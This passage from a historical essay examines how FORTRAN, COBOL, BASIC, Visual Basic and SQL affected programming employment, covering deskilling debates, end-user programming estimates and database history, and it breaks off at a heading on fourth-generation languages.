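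Backus gives the harshest account of the programmers' motives in *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976), where he calls them a "priesthood" that welcomed help with drudgery but was hostile to plans for opening programming to more people. He and Hopper were both describing opponents whom events had proved wrong, so they are hardly neutral. Backus's other explanation, that programmers had seen too many slow and oversold systems, fits the speed of the change better. Programmers defending their status would have had even more reason to resist a compiler that worked, yet within about 18 months most 704 sites were relying on one.

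In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, Hopper (1955) divided a computing job into analysis, programming, coding, debugging, running and evaluation, and said that the computer could not help with the analysis.

### COBOL: programs that managers could read

Hopper's business language, FLOW-MATIC, became one of the main sources of COBOL. Her group had studied more than 500 business programs and found that about 30 verbs were enough to describe what they did. In 1959 representatives of several computer manufacturers and users designed COBOL along similar lines. They expected beginners to write it and managers to read it. IBM's training manual *COBOL Program Fundamentals* (1967) gives COBOL's aims as a common language for every make of computer and programs that non-programmers can read easily.

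In COBOL the payroll calculation from the first section looks roughly like this:

```
MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY.
ADD BONUS TO PAY.
```

A payroll manager can read these two sentences, but as with the formula, somebody still has to find out the firm's pay rules and work out how to apply them to every record in the file.

In *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over*, Ensmenger (2003) argues that the promoters of FORTRAN and COBOL meant to remove the need for skilled programmers altogether, but instead raised their status. This probably overstates what the designers wanted, since Hopper excluded analysis from the work to be automated and Backus's team spoke of eliminating coding, but it does describe what many managers hoped for. Ensmenger argues that the languages took away tedious detail and left programmers more time for design and analysis, which carried more prestige. He cites the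 computer scientist Willis Ware, who estimated in 1965 that analysing and defining the problem took at least half of the working hours in a programming project.

COBOL arrived as the people entering the occupation were changing, though it did not turn managers into programmers. Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process* describes how universities taught mainly scientific computing, often in FORTRAN, while business employers needed people who understood accounts and inventories. Employers trained their own staff or hired from private schools, many of which required only that students have a high school diploma, be at least 18 and pay the fee. Research on selecting programmers found that a mathematics degree did not predict success. Business programming thus opened to many more people, but they still did it as a paid job.

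### Did the languages create jobs?

Easier languages could have added programming jobs in three ways.

#### More programs worth writing

The demand this required can be calculated from the cost figures. The calculation uses Backus's higher figures, in which half of the cost goes on programmers and half of the machine's time on debugging. It also uses Ware's estimate that programmers spend half their hours on analysis, and assumes that FORTRAN met its target of cutting coding and debugging to a fifth.

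| Cost of a typical job | Assembly language | FORTRAN |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers: analysis | 25 | 25 |
| Programmers: coding and debugging | 25 | 5 |
| Computer: debugging | 25 | 5 |
| Computer: running the finished program | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Spending on programmers falls by 40%, from 50 to 30, and so does the total cost. The number of programmers would therefore have stayed level if customers had kept their total spending on computing the same (an elasticity of 1), and any increase in spending would have added jobs. When pay is half the cost and nothing else gets cheaper, the elasticity must be 2 or more to keep the number of programmers from falling. The requirement is lower here because FORTRAN also saved a great deal of machine time. If debugging took only a quarter of the computer's time, the elasticity would have to be about 1.4.

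General Motors came close to the situation in the calculation. Ryckman estimated that FORTRAN at least tripled the growth rate of the computer's workload, but he based this on measurements of programmers' productivity and had no second laboratory without FORTRAN for comparison. He also said that programs became larger and more complex, so direct comparisons of cost soon stopped making sense. Much of the new work came from engineers and scientists who learned to write their own programs, not from the 15 to 20 full-time programmers. So the number of people who programmed certainly rose at General Motors, but Ryckman did not say whether the number of programming jobs did.

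#### Shorter training

When employers want more programmers than they can find, employment depends on how fast people can learn the work. According to a 1967 study cited by Ensmenger and Aspray, there were 100,000 programmers and an immediate need for 50,000 more. Service bureaus in New York gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison. In such a market, a language that a scientist could begin to use after a one-day course probably raised employment directly.

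The shortage was partly one of quality, however. Employers complained mostly that they could not find experienced programmers, and a 1968 study warned of growing numbers of badly trained ones. The System Development Corporation, which wrote the software for the SAGE air-defence system, began training programmers and analysts in 1956, a year before IBM released FORTRAN. It had trained 7,000 by 1961, a large number for an occupation of fewer than roughly 45,000 people in 1960. The demand therefore came at first from a military project, not from an easier language.

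#### Programs that move between machines

COBOL's designers wanted firms to be able to keep their programs when they changed computers, which assembly language did not allow. This could either increase or reduce the number of programming jobs. A program that outlasts its machine is a better investment, which should encourage firms to order more programs, but firms also no longer need programmers to rewrite it for the new machine.

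In practice, COBOL programs did not move easily between different manufacturers' computers, because manufacturers interpreted the language differently. In the late 1960s the US Navy, with Hopper's help, wrote a set of tests to check whether compilers followed the standard. Hopper also complained that later versions of COBOL invalidated older programs, which created work for programmers that no customer had asked for.

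#### The spread of computers

The growth in the number of computers was large enough to account for all the growth in programmers. Ensmenger puts the number of computers in the United States at more than 165,000 by the beginning of the 1970s, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 176,500 programmers in 1970, or about one per computer. In 1960 the country had 45,000 or fewer programmers and only several thousand computers, so there were probably more programmers per computer than in 1970.

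The languages may have helped to lower the ratio, but so did the sale of many small computers that needed little programming. The languages may also have contributed to the growth. Backus called the programming methods of the mid-1950s the most costly obstacle to the growth of computing. If he was right, an unknown number of the 165,000 computers found buyers only because FORTRAN and COBOL had made them cheaper to use.

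Faster machines also created demand for programs, whatever language people wrote them in. According to Hopper, the Mark I computer of the 1940s did three additions a second and UNIVAC I, for which she wrote her compilers, did 3,000, but programmers had not sped up to match. An employer with a UNIVAC therefore needed far more programs to keep it busy.

FORTRAN and COBOL most likely added programming jobs in the 1960s, because the condition for this was fairly easy to meet and employers were short of staff. Cheaper and faster computers probably added more.

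### What happened to assembly programmers

No statistics tracked assembly programmers separately. The 1970 census counted them as programmers, so a person who moved from assembly language to COBOL did not change occupation in its data. Switching languages did not take long. General Motors rewrote much of its existing assembly work in FORTRAN within eight months. Employers also had a strong reason to retrain their existing employees, because experienced staff were scarce.

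The job of "coder" did disappear. Early computing projects were meant to have a senior planner, who worked out the method, and a low-status coder, often a woman, who turned it into machine instructions. The division was never as clean as the planners wanted, because coders had to understand the problem to make a program work. Ensmenger finds that most companies stopped distinguishing between the two during the 1950s and called everyone a programmer. He attributes this to the difficulty of early machines, which took ingenuity to program. The two jobs were therefore already merging before compilers had much effect.

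Programmers kept using assembly language where speed or direct control of the machine mattered most. In late 1958, almost half of the instructions for IBM's 704s were still not produced by FORTRAN, and IBM's experimental FORTRAN III let programmers mix assembly instructions with FORTRAN statements. By the early 1960s, people in computing distinguished systems programmers, who wrote the software that ran the computer, from applications programmers, who wrote the software that its users wanted.

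### The deskilling debate

In *Programmers and Managers* (1977), the sociologist Philip Kraft argued that growth in the number of programmers hid a decline in the quality of their jobs. He drew on the Marxist labour theorist Harry Braverman, who held that managers break skilled work into simple pieces to pay less for it and control it better. Kraft thought managers were doing this to programming, leaving a few experts to design systems and most programmers to carry out their instructions. He saw structured programming, in which programmers build every program from a few standard patterns, as the main tool for this. In a related article, he also named higher-level languages and ready-made programs as causes.

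Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist and the best-known advocate of structured programming, attacked the book the next year in *A book review* (Dijkstra, 1978). He objected that Kraft had offered almost no evidence. Kraft had written, for instance, that managers routinely replaced older programmers with cheaper young ones. Dijkstra replied that he had never met a manager who would do so when competent people were so scarce, though he admitted he might not have met the average manager. His main argument was that machines had taken over the clerical part of programming and left the difficult part. Since customers had also become more ambitious, he thought programming as a whole needed more skill than before. If older, self-taught programmers had trouble finding work, he believed it was because the job had become too hard for them.

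Robert Glass, a software engineer, returned to the dispute about three decades later in *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*. He noted that Kraft had based his book on interviews with programmers and managers, so Dijkstra's complaint about evidence was a little too strong. But he found that most of Kraft's predictions had failed. Structured programming had given way to other methods, software had become more complex, and maintaining old programs had not become the routine work Kraft expected. Glass thought higher-level languages had given programmers more room for creativity, because they no longer had to deal with the details of the machine. He was less sure about the formal methods that managers imposed later.

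Kraft was probably right about what managers wanted. Ensmenger and Aspray describe many who were eager for any technology that would free them from depending on programmers. But managers still depended on programmers in the 1960s. About a quarter of programmers changed employers each year, and *Fortune* magazine reported in 1967 that programming was probably the country's best-paid technical occupation. The average skill of programmers may still have fallen as the private schools turned out beginners, even if no experienced programmer's job became simpler. According to the blog post *programming labor* (2007), Ensmenger concluded that programmers were technicians, neither routine labourers nor independent professionals.

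Later employment figures provide evidence against Kraft that neither of his critics raised. He expected most programmers to end up coding other people's designs. But that job, which US statistics call "computer programmer", has shrunk since 2000, while the number of software developers has grown.

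## BASIC

John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz, mathematicians at Dartmouth College, introduced BASIC in 1964 for students who would probably never hold a computer job. FORTRAN and COBOL, by contrast, mostly helped people who programmed for a living or whose technical work required it. According to the obituary *John G. Kemeny*, Kemeny imagined "millions of people writing their own computer programs". If those millions did work that employers would otherwise have paid programmers to do, BASIC could have reduced the demand for programmers, as terminals did for keypunch operators.

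### Why Dartmouth wanted its own language

Only about a quarter of Dartmouth's students majored in science or engineering. In a 1978 paper quoted in De Programmatica Ipsum's *Issue 059* (2023), Kurtz wrote that the others would supply most of the decision makers in business and government. He doubted that they could make sensible decisions about computers without knowing anything about computing.

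The first obstacle was the long wait for results. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Back to BASIC*, Kurtz took an early train to Boston in 1958 with a box of punched cards, handed them in at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and collected the printed results late in the afternoon. When they contained errors, he corrected the program and tried again on his next trip, two weeks later. At that rate, fixing five errors found one at a time would take ten weeks.

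Kemeny and Kurtz's solution was time-sharing. Many people sit at teletypes, typewriter-like terminals connected to one central computer, which works on each person's program for a moment in turn. If ten students each need one second of computing at the same time, even the last gets an answer in about ten seconds. Dartmouth College's *The 1960s*, a chronology, dates the first success to 4 a.m. on 1 May 1964, when two teletypes ran the same two-line program to add 2 and 2. At first the system broke down every five minutes on average.

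### What a beginner no longer had to learn

Kurtz at first thought that a simplified FORTRAN would be enough, but Kemeny persuaded him that beginners needed a new language. In the BASIC of 1964, the payroll calculation from the first section could look like this:

```
10 READ H, R, B
20 LET P = H * R + B
30 PRINT P
40 DATA 37.5, 4, 20
50 END
```

Line 10 takes the hours, rate and bonus from line 40. When the student types RUN, the teletype prints 170. To change the bonus, the student types a new line 40, which replaces the old one. Numbering the lines in tens leaves room to insert others, such as `35 GOTO 10`. With that line and more figures in line 40, the program works out each person's pay in turn until the data run out.

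The formula is the same in FORTRAN, but a beginner had to learn more to get the right answer. In FORTRAN, a name beginning with any letter from I to N normally stood for a whole number, so a beginner who called the result MONEY instead of PAY would lose the cents without warning. Programmers also had to describe the layout of the printed results. According to a Queen's University summary of Kurtz's history of BASIC, he and Kemeny removed the need to distinguish whole numbers from others, declare variables, choose an output format, or know that the computer translated the program into another form before running it.

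Dartmouth College's 1964 manual, *BASIC*, covers a first example, loops, use of the terminal and debugging in fewer than 30 pages. Students still had to work out the steps themselves, including having line 35 send the computer back to the beginning.

Kemeny and Kurtz chose simplicity whenever it conflicted with efficiency, whereas Backus's team had worried most about speed. A student's exercise might run only once, for a second, so faster code would have saved almost no time.

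Dartmouth Alumni Magazine compares two programs from 1967 for scoring ski competitions. A student at Williams College spent 50 hours writing one in FORTRAN, and a ski instructor in Vermont spent 10 hours writing a similar one in BASIC. The two had different experience and perhaps different computers, so it is unclear how much of the fivefold difference was due to the language.

### How many students used it

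Kemeny said that Dartmouth trained more than 85% of its first-year students in 1964, according to *Dartmouth's Time-Sharing System Captures College, Creates Confidence* (1971), an article in the computer trade magazine *Datamation*. By 1971, nine out of ten of the college's more than 3,000 undergraduates used its time-sharing system, and a typical student learned BASIC in two hours.

Using the system did not necessarily mean writing programs. Many students played games on it, and others searched ready-made collections of social science data. The mathematics department's estimate of how many students knew BASIC is lower, at 80% of undergraduates at the peak, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *College Computing*. Both figures come from the college, which was proud of its system and taught BASIC in a course that most students had to take. They are evidence that almost anyone at a selective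 college could learn some programming, but not that most people would choose to.

Kemeny told Datamation that he and Kurtz had worried less about "100 students who would get computer jobs" than about the thousands who would be able to use computers. Kurtz said that most of Dartmouth's best student programmers went into established scientific fields, where they used computers heavily, rather than into the computer industry. Some graduates could ask for better jobs and pay because they knew how to use computers.

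### BASIC on home computers

BASIC spread before people had computers at home. By 1971 Dartmouth's system served 15 other colleges and 35 secondary schools by telephone line. General Electric built a commercial time-sharing service on it, and Digital Equipment Corporation put BASIC on its minicomputers, which were small enough for a school or department to own. But users needed an institution to pay for the computer. The General Electric machine on which BASIC first ran cost $800,000 with its software, or about $270 for each of Dartmouth's 3,000 undergraduates.

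Kemeny expected this arrangement to last. In 1971 he doubted that small computers would enter homes in significant numbers, because he thought they could not offer a simple language or large collections of data. He expected homes to have terminals connected to a central computer, though not commonly before 1990.

Four years later MITS began selling the Altair 8800, a computer kit that cost $397, according to the Computer History Museum's *First BASIC interpreter written for the MITS Altair*. Bill Gates and Paul Allen wrote a version of BASIC for the Altair, which became Microsoft's first product. The kit's 256 bytes of memory were too few to run BASIC, so owners had to buy more. In *An Open Letter to Hobbyists* (1976), Gates wrote that a hobby computer was wasted without good software and "an owner who understands programming". Few programs were on sale, so early buyers had to write many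 of their own.

Computers that buyers could just plug in followed in 1977. The blog post *The first Microsoft product* notes that the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 all came with Microsoft's BASIC or soon ran it. Most home versions were interpreters, which translate each line as they carry it out and so run more slowly than compiled programs. Running programs this way would have been far too expensive on an IBM 704, but home users had already paid for their computers, which sat idle most of the day, so they only had to wait longer.

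Kemeny's obituary says that 10 to 12 million schoolchildren had learned BASIC by the late 1980s. It doesn't say where the figure comes from, which countries it covers or how much the children had learned. Even as a rough figure, it far exceeds the 1.5 million people who worked in all computer occupations in the United States in 1990, so the great majority of these children can't have become programmers.

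Home computers also brought back some of the difficulties that BASIC was meant to remove. Kemeny said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Co-inventor of computer code gets back to BASIC* (1985) that nearly every manufacturer sold its own version of the language. In an account of their work, Kemeny and Kurtz complained that people drawing pictures on an IBM PC had to know how many dots were on the screen, and that a program written for one of its two colour modes would not work in the other. These incompatibilities limited the market for any one program and gave programmers extra work adapting it.

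Spreadsheets then replaced BASIC for many simple jobs. In *End-User Development*, Burnett and Scaffidi trace programming by ordinary office workers to personal computers cheap enough for each worker to have one and powerful enough to run a language such as BASIC. They call spreadsheets the first major programming tool that these machines made possible. A spreadsheet formula is a small program that calculates a number from those in other cells, though the person writing it may not think of it as a program.

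### Visual Basic and its replacement

Microsoft introduced Visual Basic in 1991 for writing programs that run in windows. In a language such as C, a programmer had to write code to create each window and respond to each mouse click. In Visual Basic, the programmer drew the window on the screen, with its boxes and buttons, and wrote code only for what should happen when someone used them:

```
Private Sub Calculate_Click()
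    Pay.Text = Val(Hours.Text) * Val(Rate.Text) + Val(Bonus.Text)
End Sub
```

When someone clicks the "Calculate" button, these lines read the numbers typed in three boxes and put the pay in a fourth. Microsoft later built a version of the language into Excel, so an accountant could move from writing formulas to writing programs without leaving the spreadsheet. O'Reilly's *Low-Code and the Democratization of Programming* (2021) says that Visual Basic certainly let people who would never have learned C work with computers, and that BASIC probably did too.

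The original Visual Basic ended with version 6, which Microsoft released in 1998. In 2002 Microsoft replaced it with Visual Basic .NET, which kept much of the vocabulary but could not run many existing programs unchanged. For example, an integer variable took up twice as much memory as before, which could break a program that exchanged data with other software. Microsoft supplied a conversion tool, but programmers often had to finish the work by hand. In 2005, as standard support for version 6 was about to end, a group of programmers petitioned Microsoft to keep developing the old language. Microsoft did not, but Windows continued to run the old programs.

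Professional programmers could convert their programs, keep the old ones running or learn another language, such as Microsoft's new C#. Converting programs created paid work for some, much as changes to COBOL had earlier. People who programmed as a sideline had less reason to start again, and some probably stopped. Employment statistics can't show how many people made each choice, as was also true of assembly programmers.

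Language rankings are a poor substitute for counts of programmers, but they suggest that people kept using the original Visual Basic long after Microsoft replaced it with Visual Basic .NET in 2002. De Programmatica Ipsum reports that in 2023 the TIOBE index, which ranks languages largely by search-engine results, placed Visual Basic .NET seventh and the original 22nd.

### Counting people who program at work

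The best-known estimate of how many Americans program without being professional programmers began as a correction of an earlier one. In 1995 the software engineering researcher Barry Boehm predicted that the United States would have 55 million "performers" of end-user programming by 2005. *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers* (Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers, 2005) found that he had relied on undocumented judgments to derive the number of programmers from the number of computer users and to allow for growing computer use. A companion report, *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, adds that his figure was actually an estimate of all computer users in businesses.

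Scaffidi and colleagues estimated the size of several groups in 2012 separately, using government data on what people did with computers at work and official projections of employment by occupation, and allowing for rising computer use. The government's October 2003 survey, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005), provides a check on these estimates.

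| Americans at work | Survey, 2003 | Projection for 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Use a computer | 77 million | 90 million |
| Use spreadsheets or databases | about 49 million | over 55 million |
| Say that they program | about 12.6 million | over 13 million |
| Professional programmers | not counted separately | under 3 million |

Writers often overstate the ratio of amateur to professional programmers. Burnett and Scaffidi say end users outnumber professional developers by 30 to 1, but that ratio compares professionals with all 90 million computer users, including people who only send e-mail. Many of the 55 million spreadsheet and database users may only have typed in data or read tables.

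The closest figure to a count of people who program is the 13 million who say they do. *End-User Software Engineering and Why It Matters* treats a similar figure, 12 million, as additional to the 3 million professionals. But the government asked everyone who used a computer at work, so the total already includes the professionals. Subtracting them leaves about 10 million people who programmed at work in another occupation, a little over three for every professional.

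Even that figure depends on how people understood the question "Do you do programming?" A factory worker who set up a computer-controlled lathe might have said yes, and an accountant with hundreds of spreadsheet formulas might have said no. Nobody asked which language people used, so the number who used BASIC or Visual Basic remains uncertain. The 2012 figures, which later writers still repeat, are also projections from data now more than 20 years old. They describe end-user programming long before customers could ask AI to write software for them.

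### Did BASIC create programming jobs?

*End User Software Engineering* explains that professionals are paid to deliver and maintain software, while end users write programs to reach a goal in their own field. This difference makes it less likely that one group simply replaced the other. According to Burnett and Scaffidi, before personal computers, companies' computer departments rarely had enough staff to make all the changes users asked for. Professionals would therefore not have had time to write many of the programs that users later wrote for themselves.

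Some programs written by end users must have replaced work by professional programmers, just as ticket agents' typing replaced that of keypunch operators. But the total number of programmers and software engineers kept growing through the 1980s and 1990s, while millions of people learned BASIC.

BASIC also gave people a cheaper way into the trade. According to an essay published by O'Reilly, a technical publisher, it opened programming to "kids and garage entrepreneurs", and Microsoft began by selling a version of BASIC. Someone who had learned at home could write a stock or invoicing program for a local business too small to have employed a programmer. An invented example shows why this kind of work needed both an easy language and a cheap computer. Suppose a stock-control program is worth $10,000 to a small wholesaler, and programming costs $1,500 a week.

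| Computer | Easier language, 3 weeks' work | Harder language, 9 weeks' work |
|---|---|---|
| Minicomputer, $50,000 | $54,500 | $63,500 |
| Personal computer, $3,000 | $7,500 | $16,500 |

For a small customer, the program costs less than it is worth only with both a personal computer and the easier language, so only that combination creates a job. But a large company that would have paid for nine weeks of work anyway now needs only three. Each such company removes six weeks of paid work and each new small customer adds three, so paid work grows only if there are more than two new customers for every existing one.

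No figures here show whether the real ratio was that high. The O'Reilly essay says that easier languages and cheaper software led to more programmers, but it doesn't measure the effect. As with FORTRAN, it is hard to separate BASIC's effect from that of cheaper computers. Without the personal computer, BASIC would probably have stayed mainly in schools, colleges and firms that could pay for a shared machine. Early home computers would have needed another simple language if BASIC had not existed, and one might well have appeared.

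The effect of learning BASIC on a person's career would be easier to isolate than BASIC's effect on the whole occupation. Some schools taught BASIC, while others taught Logo, a language for children, or had no computers. Researchers could compare how many pupils from otherwise similar schools became programmers. This comparison would miss people who learned BASIC at home, and it would not show how many existing programmers lost work.

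Some computer scientists thought BASIC was bad preparation for a professional career. Dijkstra wrote that it was practically impossible to teach good programming to students who had already learned BASIC. He objected to its GOTO statement, which lets a program jump to any line and can make a long program very hard to follow. Kemeny and Kurtz replaced GOTO with clearer structures in Dartmouth's version in 1976 and said their students didn't miss it. The criticism applied more to home users, most of whom had cruder versions, but Dijkstra gave no evidence about how they fared if they became professional programmers.

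## SQL

In BASIC, as in FORTRAN and COBOL, the writer of a program had to list the steps the computer should take. In SQL, the most widely used language for getting data out of databases, the user describes the result and the database system works out the steps. Two IBM researchers, Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce, published the first version in 1974. They hoped that accountants and urban planners would use it to answer their own questions without a programmer. Like BASIC, SQL could have reduced the demand for programmers.

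### Following links from record to record

In the 1950s a company typically kept its data on magnetic tape, with a separate tape for each application. An inventory program might read its tape from beginning to end once a week and write out an updated copy. Disks, which IBM introduced in 1956, let a program go straight to any record. In the 1960s engineers used them to build database management systems, which let many applications share the same data.

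Two early database systems, IBM's IMS and General Electric's IDS, linked related records. A program could follow a link from a department's record to its first employee, then to the next, and so on. In his 1973 lecture *The Programmer as Navigator*, Charles Bachman, who designed IDS, compared the programmer's work to finding a route.

CODASYL, the organisation behind COBOL, published a proposed standard for such databases in 1971. Chamberlin (2024) recalls in *50 Years of Queries* that he and Boyce studied it as newcomers to IBM. The command for finding a record had seven formats, and its effect depended on which records the program had visited before. They thought that mastering something so complicated would give their careers a good start. Sibley's *The CODASYL Data Base Approach* (1974) works through an example of a personnel database, and its section on a COBOL program that adds one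 new employee is about 17 pages long.

### The average salary by department

Suppose a manager wants to know the average salary in each department. In a database with links, a program has to visit every department and, within each one, every employee. This version is a simplified form of the find-and-get loops in *Network Model*, a textbook appendix:

```
find first DEPARTMENT
while there is a department
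    get DEPARTMENT
    total = 0
    count = 0
    find first EMPLOYEE in this department
    while there is an employee
        get EMPLOYEE
        total = total + SALARY
        count = count + 1
        find next EMPLOYEE in this department
    print DEPARTMENT-NAME, total / count
    find next DEPARTMENT
```

Here `find` moves to a record and `get` copies it into the program. If the programmer put `get DEPARTMENT` just before the `print` line, it would fail, because by then the program has moved on to the employees. A department with no employees would make the program divide by zero. The program also depends on the links the database designer created between departments and their employees. If the manager next asked for the average salary by home town, and the designer had not provided links from towns to people, the programmer would need a different program.

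In SQL the whole request is

```
SELECT DEPT, AVG(SAL)
FROM EMP
GROUP BY DEPT
```

The system groups the rows of the employee table, EMP, by department and calculates the average salary for each. If each row also contains a home town, answering the second question only requires replacing `DEPT` with `TOWN`. No links are involved, because each employee's row contains the department's name as ordinary data. Edgar Codd, another IBM researcher, had proposed this "relational" way of organising databases in 1970.

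The system then has to find a good route by itself. Suppose a company has 100,000 employees and someone asks for a list of those in the toy department. If the department has 50 people, it is fastest to look them up in an index. If it has 60,000, reading the whole table is faster. With links, the programmer makes this choice once, and it may become a bad one as the company changes. Codd (1981) explains in *Relational Database* that a relational system keeps statistics about the data and uses them to choose. He thought the average programmer could match it only on the simplest tasks.

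Other specialists doubted that a program could choose as well as an expert, as programmers had once doubted FORTRAN's compiler. IBM built a prototype between 1973 and 1979, with a staff of about 14, partly to find out.

Codd also thought relational systems would reduce maintenance. With the older systems, even a slight change in how the computer stored the data could force programmers to revise every program that relied on the old arrangement. A relational system can find the data another way, without changes to the programs. Programmers therefore lost some repair work as well as some of the work of writing new code.

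### A language for accountants and planners

Chamberlin and Boyce introduced SQL, under its original name, in *SEQUEL* (1974). They gave two reasons for letting people describe results instead of steps. The cost of professional programming was rising fast, and the computer industry needed users who were not computer specialists, such as accountants, engineers, architects and urban planners. But they thought that people who rarely used computers would not want to learn any query language and would do better with menus or ordinary English. They also did not claim that very complex queries would be simple to write.

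*Interactive support for non-programmers* (1974), a paper from the same conference, stated that these users needed to retrieve data without writing loops or keeping track of their position in a file. It was hard to see how databases with links could offer this.

Phyllis Reisner, a psychologist at IBM, tested the language on students at San Jose State University who had no programming experience. After a few hours of instruction, they could use it reasonably well. This is fair evidence that the language was easy to learn, but weaker evidence that people could easily use it in a company, where they must also find out which tables to use and what the data in them mean.

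Fifty years later Chamberlin wrote that he and Boyce "were wrong about the predominant usage of SQL". Most SQL is used in programs that professionals write in other languages. A COBOL payroll program, for example, can contain an SQL query. The database system finds the rows and passes them one at a time to the program, which does the calculations and prints the payslips. The programmer still writes a loop to go through the rows, but no longer has to write the search. Programmers could also try out a query at a terminal before putting it into a program, and according to Codd, some of them said this made them much more productive.

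Chamberlin gives no count of SQL's users, so his judgment rests on his long experience in the field. It covers only half of the original plan. The 1974 paper also aimed to simplify programming for professionals, and that part succeeded.

### Why casual users did not take over

EDP Analyzer's *Relational Database Systems Are Here!* (1982), a trade report on the first commercial products, found them friendly to use but said managers would still have to learn SQL. It predicted that queries within queries would cause the most trouble. To list everyone with the same job title as Jones, for example, the user needs one query to find Jones's title and another that uses the result.

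#### Knowing the tables

A user has to know where the data are and what they mean. The department store in the 1974 paper keeps salary and commission in separate columns, SAL and COMM, so a query for the average of SAL understates what the sales staff earn. Nothing in the query reveals the mistake, and a newcomer has no reason to suspect that the second column exists.

#### Checking the meaning

A query can run without error and still give the wrong answer. Suppose Ann earns $80,000 and works on three projects, while Bob earns $40,000 and works on one. If someone combines the employee table with a table of project assignments before taking the average salary, Ann's salary appears three times and Bob's once, so the result is $70,000 instead of $60,000. Missing data cause similar trouble, because SQL's average leaves out employees whose salary is blank. Experienced programmers learn to test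 a query on a few rows whose answer they already know, but an accountant who writes two queries a month may not.

#### Permissions

Companies do not let everyone read the salary table. EDP Analyzer describes how a relational system can show managers certain facts about their own staff only. If such a manager ran the query for average salary by department, the result would cover only the manager's own staff, with no sign that anyone was missing. Someone also has to decide who may see what and set up the restrictions.

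#### Speed

A badly planned query could slow down the whole company's computer. In 1982, according to EDP Analyzer, relational systems could handle about 10 to 15 simple transactions a second. Searching a large database from end to end could waste a great deal of computing, so skilled administration was essential. IBM supplied a tool that copied data from a company's main databases into SQL tables, where managers could query it. This helped protect the main system, but somebody had to arrange the copying and keep the copies up to date.

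These obstacles mattered less for questions that came up every day, because a programmer could write the query once and put it behind a form on a screen. A bank clerk who types in an account number runs a query without seeing it. Chamberlin and Boyce, however, had designed SQL for questions that change from day to day and that nobody can prepare for.

### Jobs around databases

Many of the tasks that made databases hard for casual users became the work of specialists. Database administrators set permissions, plan the tables and keep the system fast. Data engineers move data between systems and reshape it so that others can query it. Data analysts write queries to answer managers' questions, which is much of what Chamberlin and Boyce expected managers and accountants to do themselves.

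Beckhusen's figures and job descriptions, which follow the 2010 list of occupations, give an official count for only one of these three jobs.

| Job | Where the 2010 census list puts it | People employed in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Database administrator | a title of its own, first used in 2000 | about 115,000 |
| Database developer | software developers | part of 1.1 million |
| Data engineer | no title | unknown |
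| Data analyst | no title | unknown |

There was about one database administrator for every ten software developers in 2014. This count doesn't show how the occupation grew in SQL's first decades, because earlier censuses listed database administrators under other titles. SQL alone did not create the work, since older databases that used links also needed careful planning. Codd called their installation "agonizingly slow" for that reason.

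Many data engineers are probably counted as software developers, database administrators or part of the "all other" computer occupations, which made up about 12% of computer workers. Many data analysts are probably not counted as computer workers. Someone who writes SQL most of the day to study a shop's customers may be classified as a market researcher, and a colleague in the finance department as a financial analyst. Most estimates of end-user programming were not designed to identify these analysts either.

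Such analysts complicate Chamberlin's verdict. He and Boyce intended SQL partly for people like an insurance analyst who did not want to become a programmer. Many analysts now use it, although they tend to be data specialists rather than the occasional users the two men expected. The number of people who write SQL may therefore have grown much faster than the number of programmers, but official figures would not show this.

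### Less code for each application, more applications

SQL clearly removed one kind of programming. Whether it increased the total amount of programming depends on how many more database applications companies ordered once each took less work. Codd pointed out that relational databases help only with the part of a program that handles shared data. The screens, calculations and printed reports still have to be written. If SQL cuts the time spent finding and storing data from four weeks to one in a ten-week application, the application takes seven weeks, and companies must order 43% more applications to keep the same number of programmers busy.

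Several facts make an increase of that size plausible. Codd began his 1981 lecture by observing that users were asking for new applications faster than computer departments could write them. While there is a backlog, programmers can spend the time they save on one application writing the next, and nobody has to lose a job. The first products also seem to have been used more often for new applications than to replace old ones. Most of the suppliers that EDP Analyzer spoke to expected customers to begin with new, smaller applications, and IBM presented its SQL product as a complement to its older database system.

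Texas Eastern, an energy company in Houston, used the SQL-based system Oracle to build a program that tracked its software projects. The company believed the work went significantly faster than it would have with conventional tools, but it gave no figures, and one company's opinion is weak evidence.

Chamberlin reports that in 2023 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ranked SQL first among programming languages in job listings, but seventh overall. The listings do not show that SQL created these jobs. Without SQL, companies with large databases would still need people to query them, and their job listings would name a different language.

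SQL probably increased the total amount of programming work, especially if that includes the work of analysts whom the statistics leave out. But, as with the earlier languages, cheaper computers may account for much of the increase, and in this case database software became cheaper too. Chamberlin attributes the "explosion of demand" for databases in the 1980s to a new generation of much cheaper minicomputers, which small companies and single departments could afford. In 1982 a relational system for a minicomputer or mainframe cost between about $30,000 and more than $100,000. From the mid-1990s, companies could get good ones, such as MySQL and PostgreSQL, for free.

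Texas Eastern, for instance, installed Oracle together with its first VAX minicomputer in 1981, so any later change in its programming staff could have been caused by either.

A better test would compare companies that had similar computers but got SQL at different times. IBM's release dates come close to allowing this comparison. IBM began delivering an SQL system for its mid-sized computers in early 1982, but the version for its large mainframes did not become generally available until 1984. Computing was getting cheaper for both groups of customers. If companies with mid-sized machines had begun to hire programmers faster during those two years, and those with large mainframes had not, SQL would be a likely cause. Researchers would need to know how many programmers each company employed, which database it used, how many applications it built and how long these took. The application data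 would help show whether extra applications had made up for the hours saved.

Even then the comparison would be imperfect. Companies with large mainframes differed from the others in many ways, and some companies in both groups may have bought SQL systems from other suppliers in the meantime. Two years may also be too short to show the effect, since most of the extra work would have come from applications that nobody had thought of in 1982.

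## Fourth-generation languages of the 1980s

Codd remarked in 1981 that users were asking for applications faster than computer departments could write them. Software companies were already selling tools meant to solve this problem, which they called fourth-generation languages. They counted machine code, assembly language and languages such as COBOL as the first three generations. In a fourth-generation language, the user states the result wanted rather than the steps to produce it. SQL fits that description, but many of the tools also laid out reports, created data-entry screens and generated whole programs. The consultant James Martin, their best-known advocate, expected users to build much of their own software with them.

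### The backlog

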